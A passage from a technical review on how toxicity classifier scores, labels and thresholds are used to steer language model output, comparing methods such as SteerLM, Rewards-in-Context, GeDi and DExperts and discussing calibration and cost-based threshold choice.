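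Maini et al. and Sam et al. used a single tag for all unsafe text, and neither tested a graded alternative, although every page had a score from 0 to 5. *Dolma*'s account of PaLM 2 doesn't mention such a comparison either. Maini et al. found that their harm classifier worked better when it learned the six scores as separate classes than when it predicted a number and rounded it. But that result is about how to produce a score, and a generator might still learn more from the number than from the class.

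MANCELLE would be well suited to a direct test because its training pipeline already computes a percentile for every active unit and then discards it. Castillo and colleagues could train a second model whose encoder also receives those percentiles, with everything else unchanged.

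## Systems that keep the number: scores in the prompt and during decoding

Some systems keep more of the classifier's score than a yes-or-no label. They write it into the generator's prompt or use it to adjust the probability of each next word. Models given a score in the prompt usually shift their output in the right direction, but often not by the requested amount. Adjusting probabilities during decoding can lower toxicity a great deal, but sometimes makes the text less fluent. Nearly all of these systems still use a threshold.

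### What a yes or no throws away

Suppose a classifier scores two posts 0.51 and 0.99, and a threshold of 0.5 labels both TOXIC. The generator's own estimate is that each post is four times as likely to be harmless as toxic. If toxic and harmless posts are equally common, and the two estimates rest on independent evidence, we can combine them with Bayes' rule by multiplying their odds. The odds that the first post is toxic are (0.51/0.49) × (1/4), which is a probability of 21%. For the second, they are (0.99/0.01) × (1/4), which is a probability of 96%. The generator should therefore treat the first post as harmless and the second as toxic, but it can't distinguish them if it receives only the labels.

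Keeping the raw score also lets a developer put off choosing a threshold. A developer who trains a model on labels cut at 0.5 has to relabel the data and retrain to adopt a stricter standard. If the model has learned the whole scale, a user can ask for a lower score instead.

Both advantages depend on the generator understanding the number, and a real model may not.

### A label with its confidence

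The first advantage has had a fairly direct test, though not on toxicity. In *Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the predictions of RoBERTa, a much smaller classifier they had trained for each task. Their method, SuperICL, puts up to 32 examples in the prompt, each with RoBERTa's label, its confidence to two decimals and the correct label. The new case follows with RoBERTa's label and confidence, and GPT-3.5 gives the final label.

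They then removed parts of the prompt. The table shows accuracy on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether a film review is positive (SST-2), and whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC).

| System | MNLI | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | 88.68 | 96.44 | 83.09 |
| GPT-3.5 with examples, without RoBERTa | 80.80 | 91.39 | 60.05 |
| SuperICL | 89.31 | 96.79 | 86.03 |
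| SuperICL without confidence | 88.75 | 96.67 | 83.09 |
| SuperICL without examples | 88.89 | 96.44 | 83.59 |
| SuperICL without examples or confidence | 88.84 | 96.44 | 83.58 |

Removing the confidence lowered accuracy on all three tasks, but only the drop on MRPC is large enough to take seriously. That drop is about 12 of the test's 408 sentence pairs, and it erased the entire gain from adding GPT-3.5 to RoBERTa. SuperICL's accuracy on MRPC ranged from 84.31 to 87.99 across five sets of prompt examples, so chance could account for part of the drop, though all five sets beat 83.09.

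GPT-3.5 overruled RoBERTa mostly when RoBERTa's confidence was low, as it should according to the argument from Bayes' rule. On MRPC, it overruled 12.5% of the labels and was right in 65% of those cases. But in the last two rows, including the confidence made almost no difference without solved examples, which suggests that GPT-3.5 had to learn what the confidence meant.

Including confidence scores doesn't stop a bad classifier from lowering the larger model's accuracy, either. On sentence pairs that people had written to fool models, RoBERTa was 30.8% accurate and GPT-3.5 alone was 54.7% accurate. When GPT-3.5 was given RoBERTa's predictions and confidence scores, its accuracy fell to 47.4%.

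SuperICL is a classification method, and Xu and colleagues did not test it on text generation. A system that explains hateful posts could receive "toxic (confidence 0.51)" in the same way. This would test the number more fairly than Tox-BART did, because Tox-BART's raw vector entered BART through a new matrix that compressed it. I expect the number would help less there than in classification, though, because BART seemed to make little use of the labels it already had.

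### SteerLM: toxicity from 0 to 9

The best-known output-control system with numbers in the prompt is NVIDIA's *SteerLM*. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) started with Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people had rated each reply between 0 and 1 on 13 attributes. They kept seven, including quality, humour and toxicity, and turned each rating into a whole number from 0 to 9, so a rating of 0.62 would become a 6. A prompt might then contain "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".

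This is still binning, with nine cuts instead of one. But the labels are digits in a known order, so what the model learns about a 6 may carry over to a 7.

Training has four steps. A language model first learns to predict the seven numbers from a prompt and reply. It then rates all the training conversations, including some that people had never rated. A second model learns to write each reply given the prompt and the numbers. Finally, the second model writes new replies with quality set to 9, the first model rates them, and the second trains on these replies with the ratings they actually received.

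To test the toxicity setting, Dong and colleagues took 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. A SteerLM model with 43 billion parameters answered the opening messages at four settings, and Perspective scored the answers:

| Requested toxicity | Average Perspective score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

The scores rise only slightly with the setting. More than half of the increase comes between 0 and 3, and a request for maximum toxicity produced an average of about 0.1. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 0.066 with no setting. Perspective may score toxicity differently from how the Open Assistant raters did, which could account for part of the gap. Dong and colleagues don't report how much the scores varied, so the difference between 6 and 9 could be due to chance.

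The humour setting behaved more like a switch, at least for one request. When asked for a joke, the model told one at 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any. Its answers changed more gradually when it was asked for a good way to spend a day. It gave a plain list at low settings, added a remark about brushing your teeth at 6, and at 9 answered "By spending it with you, of course!"

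SteerLM's toxicity figures show that the average toxicity of its output follows the order of the four settings. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, a 2026 paper on controlling two attributes at once, credits SteerLM with "excellent calibration" and gives "positivity=7/10" as an example of its settings. Calibration is a much stronger property than correct ordering, and the toxicity figures don't support the claim.

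Putting ratings in the prompt improved the replies. GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions, and Dong and colleagues expressed each model's total as a percentage of ChatGPT-3.5's. Ordinary fine-tuning on Open Assistant scored 79.7%. Adding the human ratings raised this to 96.2%, and the full method reached 104.2%. Dong and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the quality rating, which lets the model learn from poor replies without imitating them when asked for good ones. Some of the lead over ChatGPT-3.5 may reflect GPT-4's bias toward long answers, since SteerLM's averaged 1,906 characters and ChatGPT-3.5's averaged 1,193. Twelve human raters also preferred SteerLM, but by a smaller margin.

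None of this shows that ten levels work better than two, because the comparison was with no ratings. According to *HelpSteer* (2023), NVIDIA's next version went down to five levels (0 to 4), but only to match the ratings in a new dataset.

SteerLM's training doesn't check whether a reply has the requested attributes. *HelpSteer2* (2024) identifies this weakness and proposes SteerLM 2.0 as a fix. In SteerLM 2.0, the trained model writes several replies to the same request, and an extra loss pushes it towards those that better match the requested values. Some evidence also suggests that SteerLM makes text less fluent. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues built their own version for dialogue, its perplexity became very large, while the perplexity of their word-label method stayed close to that of the starting model. Their version collected ratings and training replies differently from NVIDIA's,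 so the problem may not affect the original.

### Rewards-in-Context: one decimal place

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts scores from several reward models in the prompt, for example one for how harmless a reply is and another for how helpful. These scores are finer than the few discrete levels used by a model like SteerLM. Yang, Pan and colleagues suspect that such levels keep a model from generalising to rewards higher than those in its training data.

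They first normalise each reward by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, then round to one decimal. If harmlessness averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a reply that scores 0.62 gets "0.6", meaning 0.6 standard deviations above average. The size of the rounding step therefore depends on how spread out the scores are, whereas NVIDIA's MEDA-R, which did poorly, used raw decimals. The normalised values run from about −4 to 4, which allows around 80 labels.

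Some of these labels are much rarer than others. If the rewards follow a bell curve, about 4% of replies are labelled 0.0 and only 0.04% are labelled 3.0. A dataset of 160,000 replies would then have about 6,400 examples labelled 0.0, 70 labelled 3.0, and two labelled 4.0, which is roughly the label a user requests when asking for the most harmless reply possible.

Yang and colleagues respond by having the model write 20,000 new replies to prompts that request high rewards. Before training further, they score these replies and discard any that fall below a cut-off on every reward, typically the 70th percentile. The system was built to avoid coarse labels, but it still uses a quantile threshold to choose its training data. In their tests, most of the gain from this stage came from the new replies, and the threshold added only a little.

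Requesting higher rewards produced higher rewards on average. With two rewards, helpfulness and harmlessness, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model could also trade one for the other. One user asked how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed the documents to forge. With equal weights, it gave ordinary advice about applying for jobs. With all the weight on harmlessness, it asked what a fake identity was.

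At the harmless end of the scale, the model often said that it didn't understand, as in the last answer. Such replies are safe but useless. Yang and colleagues still got better combinations of the two rewards than with reinforcement learning, using about a tenth of the computing time. But they measured this with the same reward models that had labelled the training data, so the result is weak evidence of how fluent the text was.

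The method also failed when two rewards were correlated. With correlations of 0.60 and 0.35, the output seemed to respond to only one of the rewards. This would be a problem for toxicity scores, because a post that scores high for insult usually also scores high for toxicity. A developer who put both scores in the prompt might find that only one had an effect.

### Newer models and numerical settings

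SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context had to train their models to interpret the numbers. Newer models can take a numerical setting in an ordinary prompt, and several recent papers test how well they follow it, though none of these tests is about toxicity.

*Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) reports the most favourable results. Its prompts set personality traits by number, and the models then fill in personality questionnaires. The correlation between the setting and the questionnaire score was mostly above 0.85, but it could be much lower when the prompt described a trait only briefly. For Llama 3's openness, it was 0.49 with a brief description and 0.82 with a detailed one. But a questionnaire is an easy test, since a model told to be very open can just agree that it is open, and the score doesn't show whether the model's writing changes by the same amount.

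*GenCtrl* (2026) tested whether three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters could write a story at a requested level of formality. The researchers told each model what level it had produced and let it try again. Within five turns, none could reach the full range of levels, but two could when the prompt also contained five examples. Even then, the models often overshot badly, although the feedback included both the requested level and the last result. Larger models were more accurate, but the improvement stopped at about 4 billion parameters.

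Words may be no more precise than numbers. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) tested the conversion from words to numbers by giving Claude Haiku ten words of increasing strength, from "slightly" to "drastically", and asking it to choose how much of a resource to allocate. Over 6,620 runs, the ten words produced only five different median amounts, and the four weakest shared the same median. If a developer replaces scores with "slightly toxic" and "somewhat toxic", the model may treat the two labels as the same unless training teaches it the difference.

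### GeDi: using probabilities word by word

Decoding methods avoid asking the generator to understand a number. They apply it from outside, at every word.

Let x be the text so far and w a candidate for the next word. We want the probability of w given that the text is non-toxic. By Bayes' rule,

p(w | x, non-toxic) = p(w | x) · p(non-toxic | x, w) / p(non-toxic | x).

The denominator is the same for every candidate word, so it only rescales the results and we can drop it. Adding the strength setting ω gives the rule that Krause and colleagues use:

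p(w | x, non-toxic) ∝ p(w | x) · p(non-toxic | x, w)^ω

With ω = 1, this is exactly Bayes' rule. They use values above 1, which deliberately exaggerate the classifier's opinion.

To compute p(non-toxic | x, w) for every word in GPT-2's vocabulary, an ordinary classifier would have to process the text again with each candidate word added, about 50,000 times per step. GeDi gets all these probabilities from a small language model trained to generate toxic or non-toxic text, depending on a control code. It runs this model twice, once with each code. If a word is much more likely with the non-toxic code than with the toxic one, the word is evidence that the text is non-toxic.

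Suppose the text so far is "People who disagree with me are", it fits both codes equally well, and only three words can follow. With invented numbers:

| Next word | Generator's probability | Small model, non-toxic code | Small model, toxic code | Chance of non-toxic text | Result, ω = 1 | Result, ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 56% | 43% |
| welcome | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 40% | 56% |
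| scum | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 3% | 0.3% |

For "welcome", the chance of non-toxic text is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.02) = 0.90. Multiplying by the generator's 0.20 gives 0.18, and the three products add up to 0.445, so the final probability with ω = 1 is 40%. With ω = 2, the probability of "scum" falls almost to zero, but "welcome" also becomes more likely than "wrong", which was harmless and the most natural word. A stronger setting can therefore make text less fluent.

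GeDi is fast for a method of this kind. GPT-2 XL took 0.060 seconds to generate a token on its own and 0.095 seconds with GeDi. With PPLM, an earlier method that repeatedly adjusts the generator's internal state, it took 3.1 seconds.

### DExperts: two opposing models

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two separate models, an expert trained on non-toxic comments and an anti-expert trained on toxic ones. If these give a word the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, the rule is

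p̃(w | x) ∝ p(w | x) · (p⁺ / p⁻)^α

Liu and colleagues set α to 2. The ratio in DExperts has no upper limit, whereas GeDi's factor can never exceed 1 and so can only lower a word's probability before rescaling. If the expert and anti-expert gave the same probabilities as GeDi's small model in the example, "welcome" would have a ratio of 9, a factor of 81 and a final probability of 97%. To keep large factors from promoting words that make no sense, DExperts samples only from words to which the original generator already gives a high probability.

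The contrast between the two models does most of the work. These are results for GPT-2 large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts:

| System | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| Expert alone | 0.464 | 40.61 |
| GPT-2 trained further on the least toxic 2% of web text | 0.360 | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.02 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.41 |

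The expert learned only from comments that no rater found toxic, yet the text it wrote alone was almost as toxic as GPT-2's. Combining GPT-2 with the anti-expert reduced toxicity far more. DExperts matched GeDi with an anti-expert trained on only about 650 toxic comments.

The method also works on a generator whose weights are private. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity probability of a small GPT-3 model from 0.515 to 0.111, although OpenAI's service showed them only the 100 most likely words at each step.

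### The price in fluency

GeDi more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity, and DExperts raised it by 27%. These increases look much larger in the Quark paper, where Lu and colleagues list the same perplexities for GeDi and DExperts next to 11.31 for plain GPT-2. They probably copied the two figures from Liu and colleagues and measured GPT-2's perplexity differently. Quark raised perplexity by 10% over its own baseline, so it still seems to reduce fluency less than DExperts does, but the difference is much smaller than the Quark paper's figures suggest.

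Human readers noticed less of a difference. Those in Liu and colleagues' test judged DExperts as fluent as GPT-2. In Krause and colleagues' test, the better version of GeDi scored 3.44 out of 4 for linguistic quality, compared with 3.23 for GPT-2 XL, while average toxicity fell from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3. However, Krause and colleagues always took the most probable word, while Liu and colleagues drew words at random, which makes odd text more likely when the distribution is distorted.

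### Decoding methods from 2025 and 2026

An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, reran both older methods on Llama 3 models. When they controlled politeness with the 8-billion-parameter model, GeDi's perplexity was again high, at 51.97, compared with 18.58 for asking in the prompt and 15.62 for DExperts. When they controlled reading level, all three approaches had perplexities between 11 and 14. So whether these methods raise perplexity, and by how much, depends heavily on the method and the task.

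Their own method, SWAI, needs no extra model. It scores each token by how much more often it occurs in, say, toxic text than in other text. At each step it takes the generator's most likely tokens, picks the few with the highest scores and raises all of them by the same fixed amount. The score is fine-grained, but SWAI uses it only to sort tokens into favoured and not favoured, which in effect gives each token a label.

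SWAI and DExperts did about equally well on toxicity when An and colleagues tested whether they could produce toxic text on request as well as avoid it. SWAI was right in 78.3% of cases and DExperts in 76.9%, but DExperts had the higher F1 score (0.585 compared with 0.552) because SWAI often failed to produce what was requested. These results weakly support An and colleagues' statement that SWAI consistently beats earlier decoding methods. They also don't show how either method would do at detoxification, where toxic text is never requested.

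*Mimicking How Humans Interpret Out-of-Context Sentences Through Controlled Toxicity Decoding* (Trusca and Allein, 2025) describes the system whose task is closest to Tox-BART's. The system writes several interpretations of a Reddit sentence, using the sentence's raw toxicity score as a target. It makes toxic words more likely when the interpretation so far is less toxic than the sentence, and less likely when it is more toxic. It loosens this control for more toxic sentences, because people's interpretations of those vary more. It also alternates between milder and harsher interpretations.

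With all three rules, the interpretations were closer in meaning to human ones. COMET, a machine translation metric, rose from 82.4 to 85.8 for BART and from 86.2 to 91.1 for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Perplexity barely changed. These results are much better than Tox-BART's with raw scores, and the method added no new layers to the model.

It's less clear that the toxicity score caused the gain. For BART, the correlation between the toxicity of the system's interpretations and the human ones rose only from 0.43 to 0.46, much less than the variation between runs. The adjustment is also tiny for toxic sentences. Trusca and Allein add or subtract λ times a word's toxicity from its log-probability, with λ = 1/(100 × the sentence's score). For a sentence scored 0.47, λ is 0.021, so even the most toxic word becomes only about 2% more or less likely relative to a harmless one. For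 Llama, matching the sentence's toxicity without the alternating rule lowered COMET. Much of the gain may come from variety among the interpretations.

Some recent work still relies on old benchmark figures. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026), which steers a model by amplifying its internal features, tests detoxification on GPT-2. Its toxicity probabilities and perplexities for two earlier methods are identical to those in Liu and colleagues' 2021 paper. The toxicity figures come from an older version of Perspective, so they are a poor baseline for new results.

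### Where a threshold returns

GeDi and DExperts use graded probabilities at every step, but those probabilities come from models trained on labels. For DExperts, Liu and colleagues trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the raters had marked toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no rater had marked toxic. They used two thresholds and left out the comments in between, much as NVIDIA did. Moving those thresholds would change what the decoding rule treats as toxic.

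GeDi also uses a threshold during decoding. After adjusting the probabilities, Krause and colleagues filter the candidate words. They keep any word whose chance of being non-toxic, according to the classifier, is above a value τ, and add the next safest words if the ones they kept are too improbable. They report that the adjustment mattered most and that the filter helped when they wanted stronger control. In Trusca and Allein's system, the threshold is the sentence's own score, so it differs from sentence to sentence. For a sentence scored 0.47, the system pushes an interpretation scored 0.46 towards toxic words and one scored 0.48 away from them.

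The evaluation often uses a threshold too. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) describes a method that makes continuous adjustments to a model's internal activations, but the researchers evaluate it by the fraction of continuations that a classifier labels as toxic.

A service with many users also needs thresholds to limit who can request toxic text. Dong and colleagues point out that SteerLM lets anyone request toxic or violent replies, which a game writer might want and a malicious user could abuse. They suggest letting users control only some of the attributes unless they can show an acceptable purpose. If a service fixes toxicity at 0 for most users but lets game writers raise it, its operators have to choose a maximum, such as 6.

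Such a setting doesn't guarantee how toxic a particular reply will be. SteerLM's average of 0.063 at the lowest setting could mean that every reply scored 0.063, or that 6% of them scored close to 1. To enforce a limit, the service has to score each finished reply and reject those above a threshold. Yang and colleagues likewise recommend additional checks and filters for systems like theirs. The service could reject replies above 0.2 for children and above 0.7 for adults, and it could change either limit without retraining the generator.

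## Where to cut the score, and what the cut costs

Turning a toxicity score into a label almost always loses some information, but not much if few texts score near the threshold. Where to put the threshold depends mainly on what the label is for. A label used to send posts to moderators shouldn't flag too many harmless ones, but a label used to request non-toxic text can have a much lower threshold, because keeping toxic text out of the non-toxic group matters most. A low threshold can make a model write worse, though. It can also teach the model to avoid harmless text about gay people and other minorities, because toxicity classifiers often score such text too high.

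### How much information a label loses

Suppose a calibrated classifier returns only the scores 0.05, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.5 turns the lower two into NOT_TOXIC and the upper two into TOXIC. In the first example, 48% of texts score 0.05, 48% score 0.95, 2% score 0.45 and 2% score 0.55. Half of all texts are then toxic, so without a score we have one bit of uncertainty about whether a text is toxic.

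A score of 0.05 or 0.95 reduces this uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.286 bits. A score of 0.45 or 0.55 leaves 0.993 bits, almost as much as a coin toss. The average is 0.96 × 0.286 + 0.04 × 0.993 = 0.315 bits, so the score provides 1 − 0.315 = 0.685 bits of information. With only the label, 6.6% of the NOT_TOXIC texts are toxic, which leaves 0.351 bits of uncertainty. The label provides 0.649 bits, about 5% less than the score.

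The loss is much larger if a quarter of the texts get each score:

| Share of texts with each score | Exact score | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48%, 2%, 2%, 48% | 0.685 bits | 0.649 bits | 0.685 bits |
| 25% each | 0.360 bits | 0.189 bits | 0.357 bits |

With equal shares, two labels lose nearly half of the information. A third label for the two middle scores, 0.45 and 0.55, recovers almost all of it because those scores mean nearly the same thing. Leaving the middle of the scale unlabelled, as NVIDIA did, has a similar effect.

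Lowering the threshold from the usual 0.5 to 0.4 would nearly double the number of samples labeled toxic in the web text that Prabhumoye and colleagues scored. In that corpus, 4.1% of samples scored 0.5 or more, and another 3.9% scored between 0.4 and 0.5.

Applying a threshold to each score separately can also discard information that the scores provide together. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), Yadav, who wasn't involved in Tox-BART, tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 rated comments from the Civil Comments dataset. The closeness of the model's toxicity score to 0.5 didn't help to identify the comments that raters disagreed about, but raters did tend to disagree about comments with borderline scores for several attributes, such as threat and insult. Yes-or-no labels lose this information because a borderline score gets the same label as a clear one. The pattern depends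 on the classifier, though. Perspective's toxicity score predicted disagreement better than its separate attribute scores did.

Labels carry less information than scores, but the same combinations of labels recur in the training data. Six yes-or-no labels have 64 possible combinations, while six scores with two decimals have 101⁶, or about 10¹². Three levels for each attribute would be a reasonable compromise. They might preserve most of the information, and each of the 3⁶ = 729 combinations would have an average of 49 posts in Tox-BART's larger training set. The Tox-BART experiments didn't test three levels.

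### Setting the threshold by cost

If the score is a true probability, a simple rule gives the best threshold. Let p be the probability that a text is toxic. Let C_FN be the cost of a false negative (giving a toxic text the non-toxic label) and C_FP the cost of a false positive (giving a harmless text the toxic label). The non-toxic label has an expected cost of p · C_FN, and the toxic label has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_FP. The toxic label is the cheaper choice when p is above

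t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a toxic text is as bad as flagging a harmless one, the threshold is 0.5. If missing a toxic text is five times as bad, the threshold is 1/6, or 0.167, the value in Yadav's main example. If flagging a harmless text is three times as bad as missing a toxic one, the threshold is 0.75.

Used in reverse, the rule shows how bad a miss must be, compared with a false alarm, to justify a given threshold. NVIDIA's limit of 0.1 for the non-toxic label would be right if a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm. Korbak and colleagues' threshold of 0.00056 would require a miss to be about 1,800 times as bad.

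A developer may have a third option, such as asking a human or leaving the text unlabelled. Yadav gives this option a fixed penalty of 0.5, compared with 5 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. The expected penalties of the other two options are 5p and 1 − p, so the third option is best when both are above 0.5, or when p is between 0.1 and 0.5. NVIDIA's two thresholds happen to be the same values.

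However, p may not measure the chance of a mistake. Yadav points out that a comment half of the raters call toxic doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of being toxic. The raters may have different values, in which case no label is correct for all of them.

The rule also assumes that each mistake does the same harm, no matter how many there are. This is reasonable for moderation but less so for conditional training. Wrongly excluding one clean text from the non-toxic group does almost no harm when millions remain, but the harm grows as the group shrinks. Quark generated less fluent text when its best group was smaller. A developer can use the rule for a first guess, but should train with several thresholds and compare the results.

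Different users may also want different thresholds. In a bachelor's thesis, *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding*, Coroi (2026) gave each user six thresholds, one for each kind of toxicity. Each threshold was the median Detoxify score of the chatbot replies the user had accepted. During decoding, the system penalised a word only if it raised the text's score above one of these thresholds.

The thresholds brought the toxicity of the replies about 15% closer to what each user had accepted, and perplexity rose by no more than about 0.2. A version that penalised toxic words at every step, without thresholds, brought it 21% closer overall. The thresholds worked well on the prompts they affected, but those were only about 13% of the total. The users had rated the replies in a study of helpfulness, so their choices are only a rough guide to how much toxicity they would tolerate.

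### When the score isn't a probability

The cost rule can give badly wrong thresholds if the classifier is poorly calibrated. In Yadav's test, when the commercial model scored comments at 0.97, an average of only 49% of raters called them toxic.

Researchers usually summarize such errors with the expected calibration error. They group texts by score, measure the gap between the average score and the actual frequency in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The commercial model's error on ordinary comments was 0.33. Yadav then recalibrated the model by replacing each score with the share of raters who had objected to comments with similar scores, which lowered the error to 0.13. A raw score of 0.5 became 0.24, so a threshold of 0.5 on the raw scores was equivalent to a threshold of 0.24 on the recalibrated ones.

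Perspective did much better in the same study, with an error of 0.09 on 435 comments. The version of Detoxify trained on Civil Comments had an error of 0.13, and one trained on Wikipedia comments had 0.24. But half of the comments were toxic, the same unrealistic balance that Hartmann and colleagues criticise in Jigsaw's own adjustment of the scores. So the result doesn't settle whether the scores are calibrated on ordinary text, where toxic posts are much rarer.

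To see how much the balance could matter, suppose the scores are accurate on a half-toxic set, and a developer applies them to a corpus in which 4% of texts are toxic. If nothing else differs, then by Bayes' rule each text's odds of toxicity are 0.04/0.96, or 1/24, of the odds its score implies. A text scored 0.5 has a 4% chance of being toxic, and one scored 0.9 has a 27% chance. To flag texts with a true probability above 0.167, the developer would have to set the raw-score threshold at 0.83.

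NVIDIA's corpus gives some reason to suspect a problem of this kind. If its Perspective scores were true probabilities, at least 9% of all samples would be toxic despite scoring below 0.5, the usual threshold, which is more than twice the 4.1% that scored above it. Either most of the toxic text in the corpus scored below the threshold, or the scores were too high for ordinary web text. The second seems more likely.

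Language models used as classifiers tend to be overconfident too. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, and all six were more confident than accurate. Temperature scaling corrects for this by dividing the log-odds of each score by a number fitted to labelled examples. The best number ranged from 2.7 for one model to 9.0 for another. A score of 0.99 would become 0.85 with the first number and 0.62 with the second.

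Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to between a third and a sixth of what it was. It leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it doesn't affect labels assigned with that threshold, but any other threshold now corresponds to a different original score. It also preserves the order of the scores, so it can't improve how well a classifier ranks texts.

A classifier can label text accurately at one threshold and still give unreliable probabilities. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which compares several safety classifiers, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate, but their confidence scores were less reliable than those of LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average calibration error (0.0875). A developer who wants to use the cost rule therefore has to test calibration separately from accuracy.

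### How clean each label is

Even a good classifier makes mistakes, and the threshold determines which label they end up under. Suppose 4.14% of texts are truly toxic, the share of NVIDIA's samples that scored 0.5 or more. The table compares two invented thresholds for the same classifier:

| Threshold | Toxic texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | Toxic share under the non-toxic label | Toxic share under the toxic label |
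|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 70% | 2% | 1.3% | 60% |
| Lower | 95% | 30% | 0.3% | 12% |

Of 100,000 texts, 4,140 are toxic. The higher threshold labels 1,242 of them non-toxic, along with 93,943 harmless texts. The lower threshold misses only 207 toxic texts, but it labels 28,758 harmless texts toxic, along with the 3,933 toxic texts it catches.

The lower threshold would be a very poor choice for moderation, since 88% of the flagged posts would be harmless. It may be the better choice for output control, because the user asks only for non-toxic text and the model imitates the texts with that label. It therefore matters little that the toxic label is mostly wrong. If the model produced toxic text at the same rate as it appears among the texts labeled non-toxic, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 would be 28% with the higher threshold and 7% with the lower one. Without labels,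 it would be 65%.

This argument doesn't apply to every form of output control. DExperts steers away from a model of toxic text, so its toxic group also needs to contain little non-toxic text. Two thresholds with a gap between them can keep both groups fairly pure.

Flagging more text helps only if the classifier also catches more toxic text. Among texts labeled non-toxic, the odds of toxicity are the original odds multiplied by the share of toxic texts missed and divided by the share of harmless texts not flagged. In Hu's tests, Llama 3.1 flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, so the odds would be multiplied by 0.077/0.152, or about a half. Gemma 2 missed about as many harmful items but flagged only 27% of harmless ones, so its multiplier would be about a tenth. Text that Gemma 2 labeled non-toxic would therefore be far less likely to be toxic, even though it flagged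 much less.

High accuracy can also be misleading when toxic text is rare. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a classifier that classified 94% of 4,000 Civil Comments texts correctly but missed 120 of the 316 toxic ones. As a result, 3.3% of the texts it labelled non-toxic were toxic, compared with 7.9% of the whole set. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, accounts for rarity by calculating what share of flagged messages would be harmful if 1%, 5% or 10% of all messages were.

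Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, measured how many toxic chatbot prompts a classifier catches when it may flag only a small share of harmless ones. They tested Meta's Llama Guard and their own method, MULI, which uses a chatbot's probabilities for the first word of its reply. A high probability of "Sorry", for example, suggests that the prompt is toxic. The last two columns apply their results to a corpus that is 4.14% toxic:

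| Classifier | Harmless prompts flagged | Toxic prompts caught | Toxic share under the non-toxic label | Toxic share under the toxic label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 10% | 90.9% | 0.4% | 28% |
| Llama Guard | 1% | 49.7% | 2.1% | 68% |
| Llama Guard | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.9% | 69% |
| MULI | 1% | 81.2% | 0.8% | 78% |

At the strictest limit on false alarms, Llama Guard's non-toxic label would be almost useless, because nearly all toxic text would get it too. MULI does better on both labels at the same limit, though it was trained on prompts from the same dataset. Classifiers that reason before classifying text can have a similar problem. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that one such classifier kept only about a tenth of its recall when it was allowed to flag at most 1% of harmless content.

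### What a low threshold does to the writing

To measure how much a low threshold worsens a model, Welbl and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, a collection of web pages, after removing documents above a given Perspective score. They measured loss, the logarithm of perplexity on held-out text, so lower is better.

| Highest score kept | Share of documents kept | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Loss |
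|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0.44 | 2.37 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.28 | 2.42 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.20 | 2.48 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.17 | 2.66 |

The first filter reduced toxicity the most and raised the loss slightly. The last step, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05, reduced the toxicity probability by only 0.03 and raised the loss by 0.18. The resulting model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size.

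Labels should harm the model less than filters at the same threshold, because the model still learns grammar and facts from the texts a filter would remove. But the gains from a stricter threshold may shrink, as they do with filters. Human raters disagreed with most of the high Perspective scores that remained after strong detoxification, so some of the last improvements in score may not have made the text less toxic.

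### Sentences, samples and documents

The right threshold also depends on how much text the classifier scores at once. Suppose a document has one insult scored 0.95 and 29 harmless sentences scored 0.05. The average is 0.08, so a label based on the average would mark the whole document, including the insult, as non-toxic. Labelling a document toxic if any sentence reaches 0.5 would catch the insult but also mislabel more harmless documents. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless sentences, independently of each other, 45% of harmless 30-sentence documents would get the toxic label.

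Labelling each sentence separately avoids both problems but removes context, so a sentence that quotes an insult to condemn it may look like the insult itself. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found that language models given single sentences often called 60–70% of them harmful when 10–40% were. The models caught most of the harmful sentences, but often fewer than 30% of the sentences they flagged were harmful.

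Very short excerpts also cause mistakes. Welbl and colleagues note that stopping a text after a fixed number of tokens can cut a word in half and leave a fragment that looks like a swear word. Perspective tended to agree more with human raters on longer continuations.

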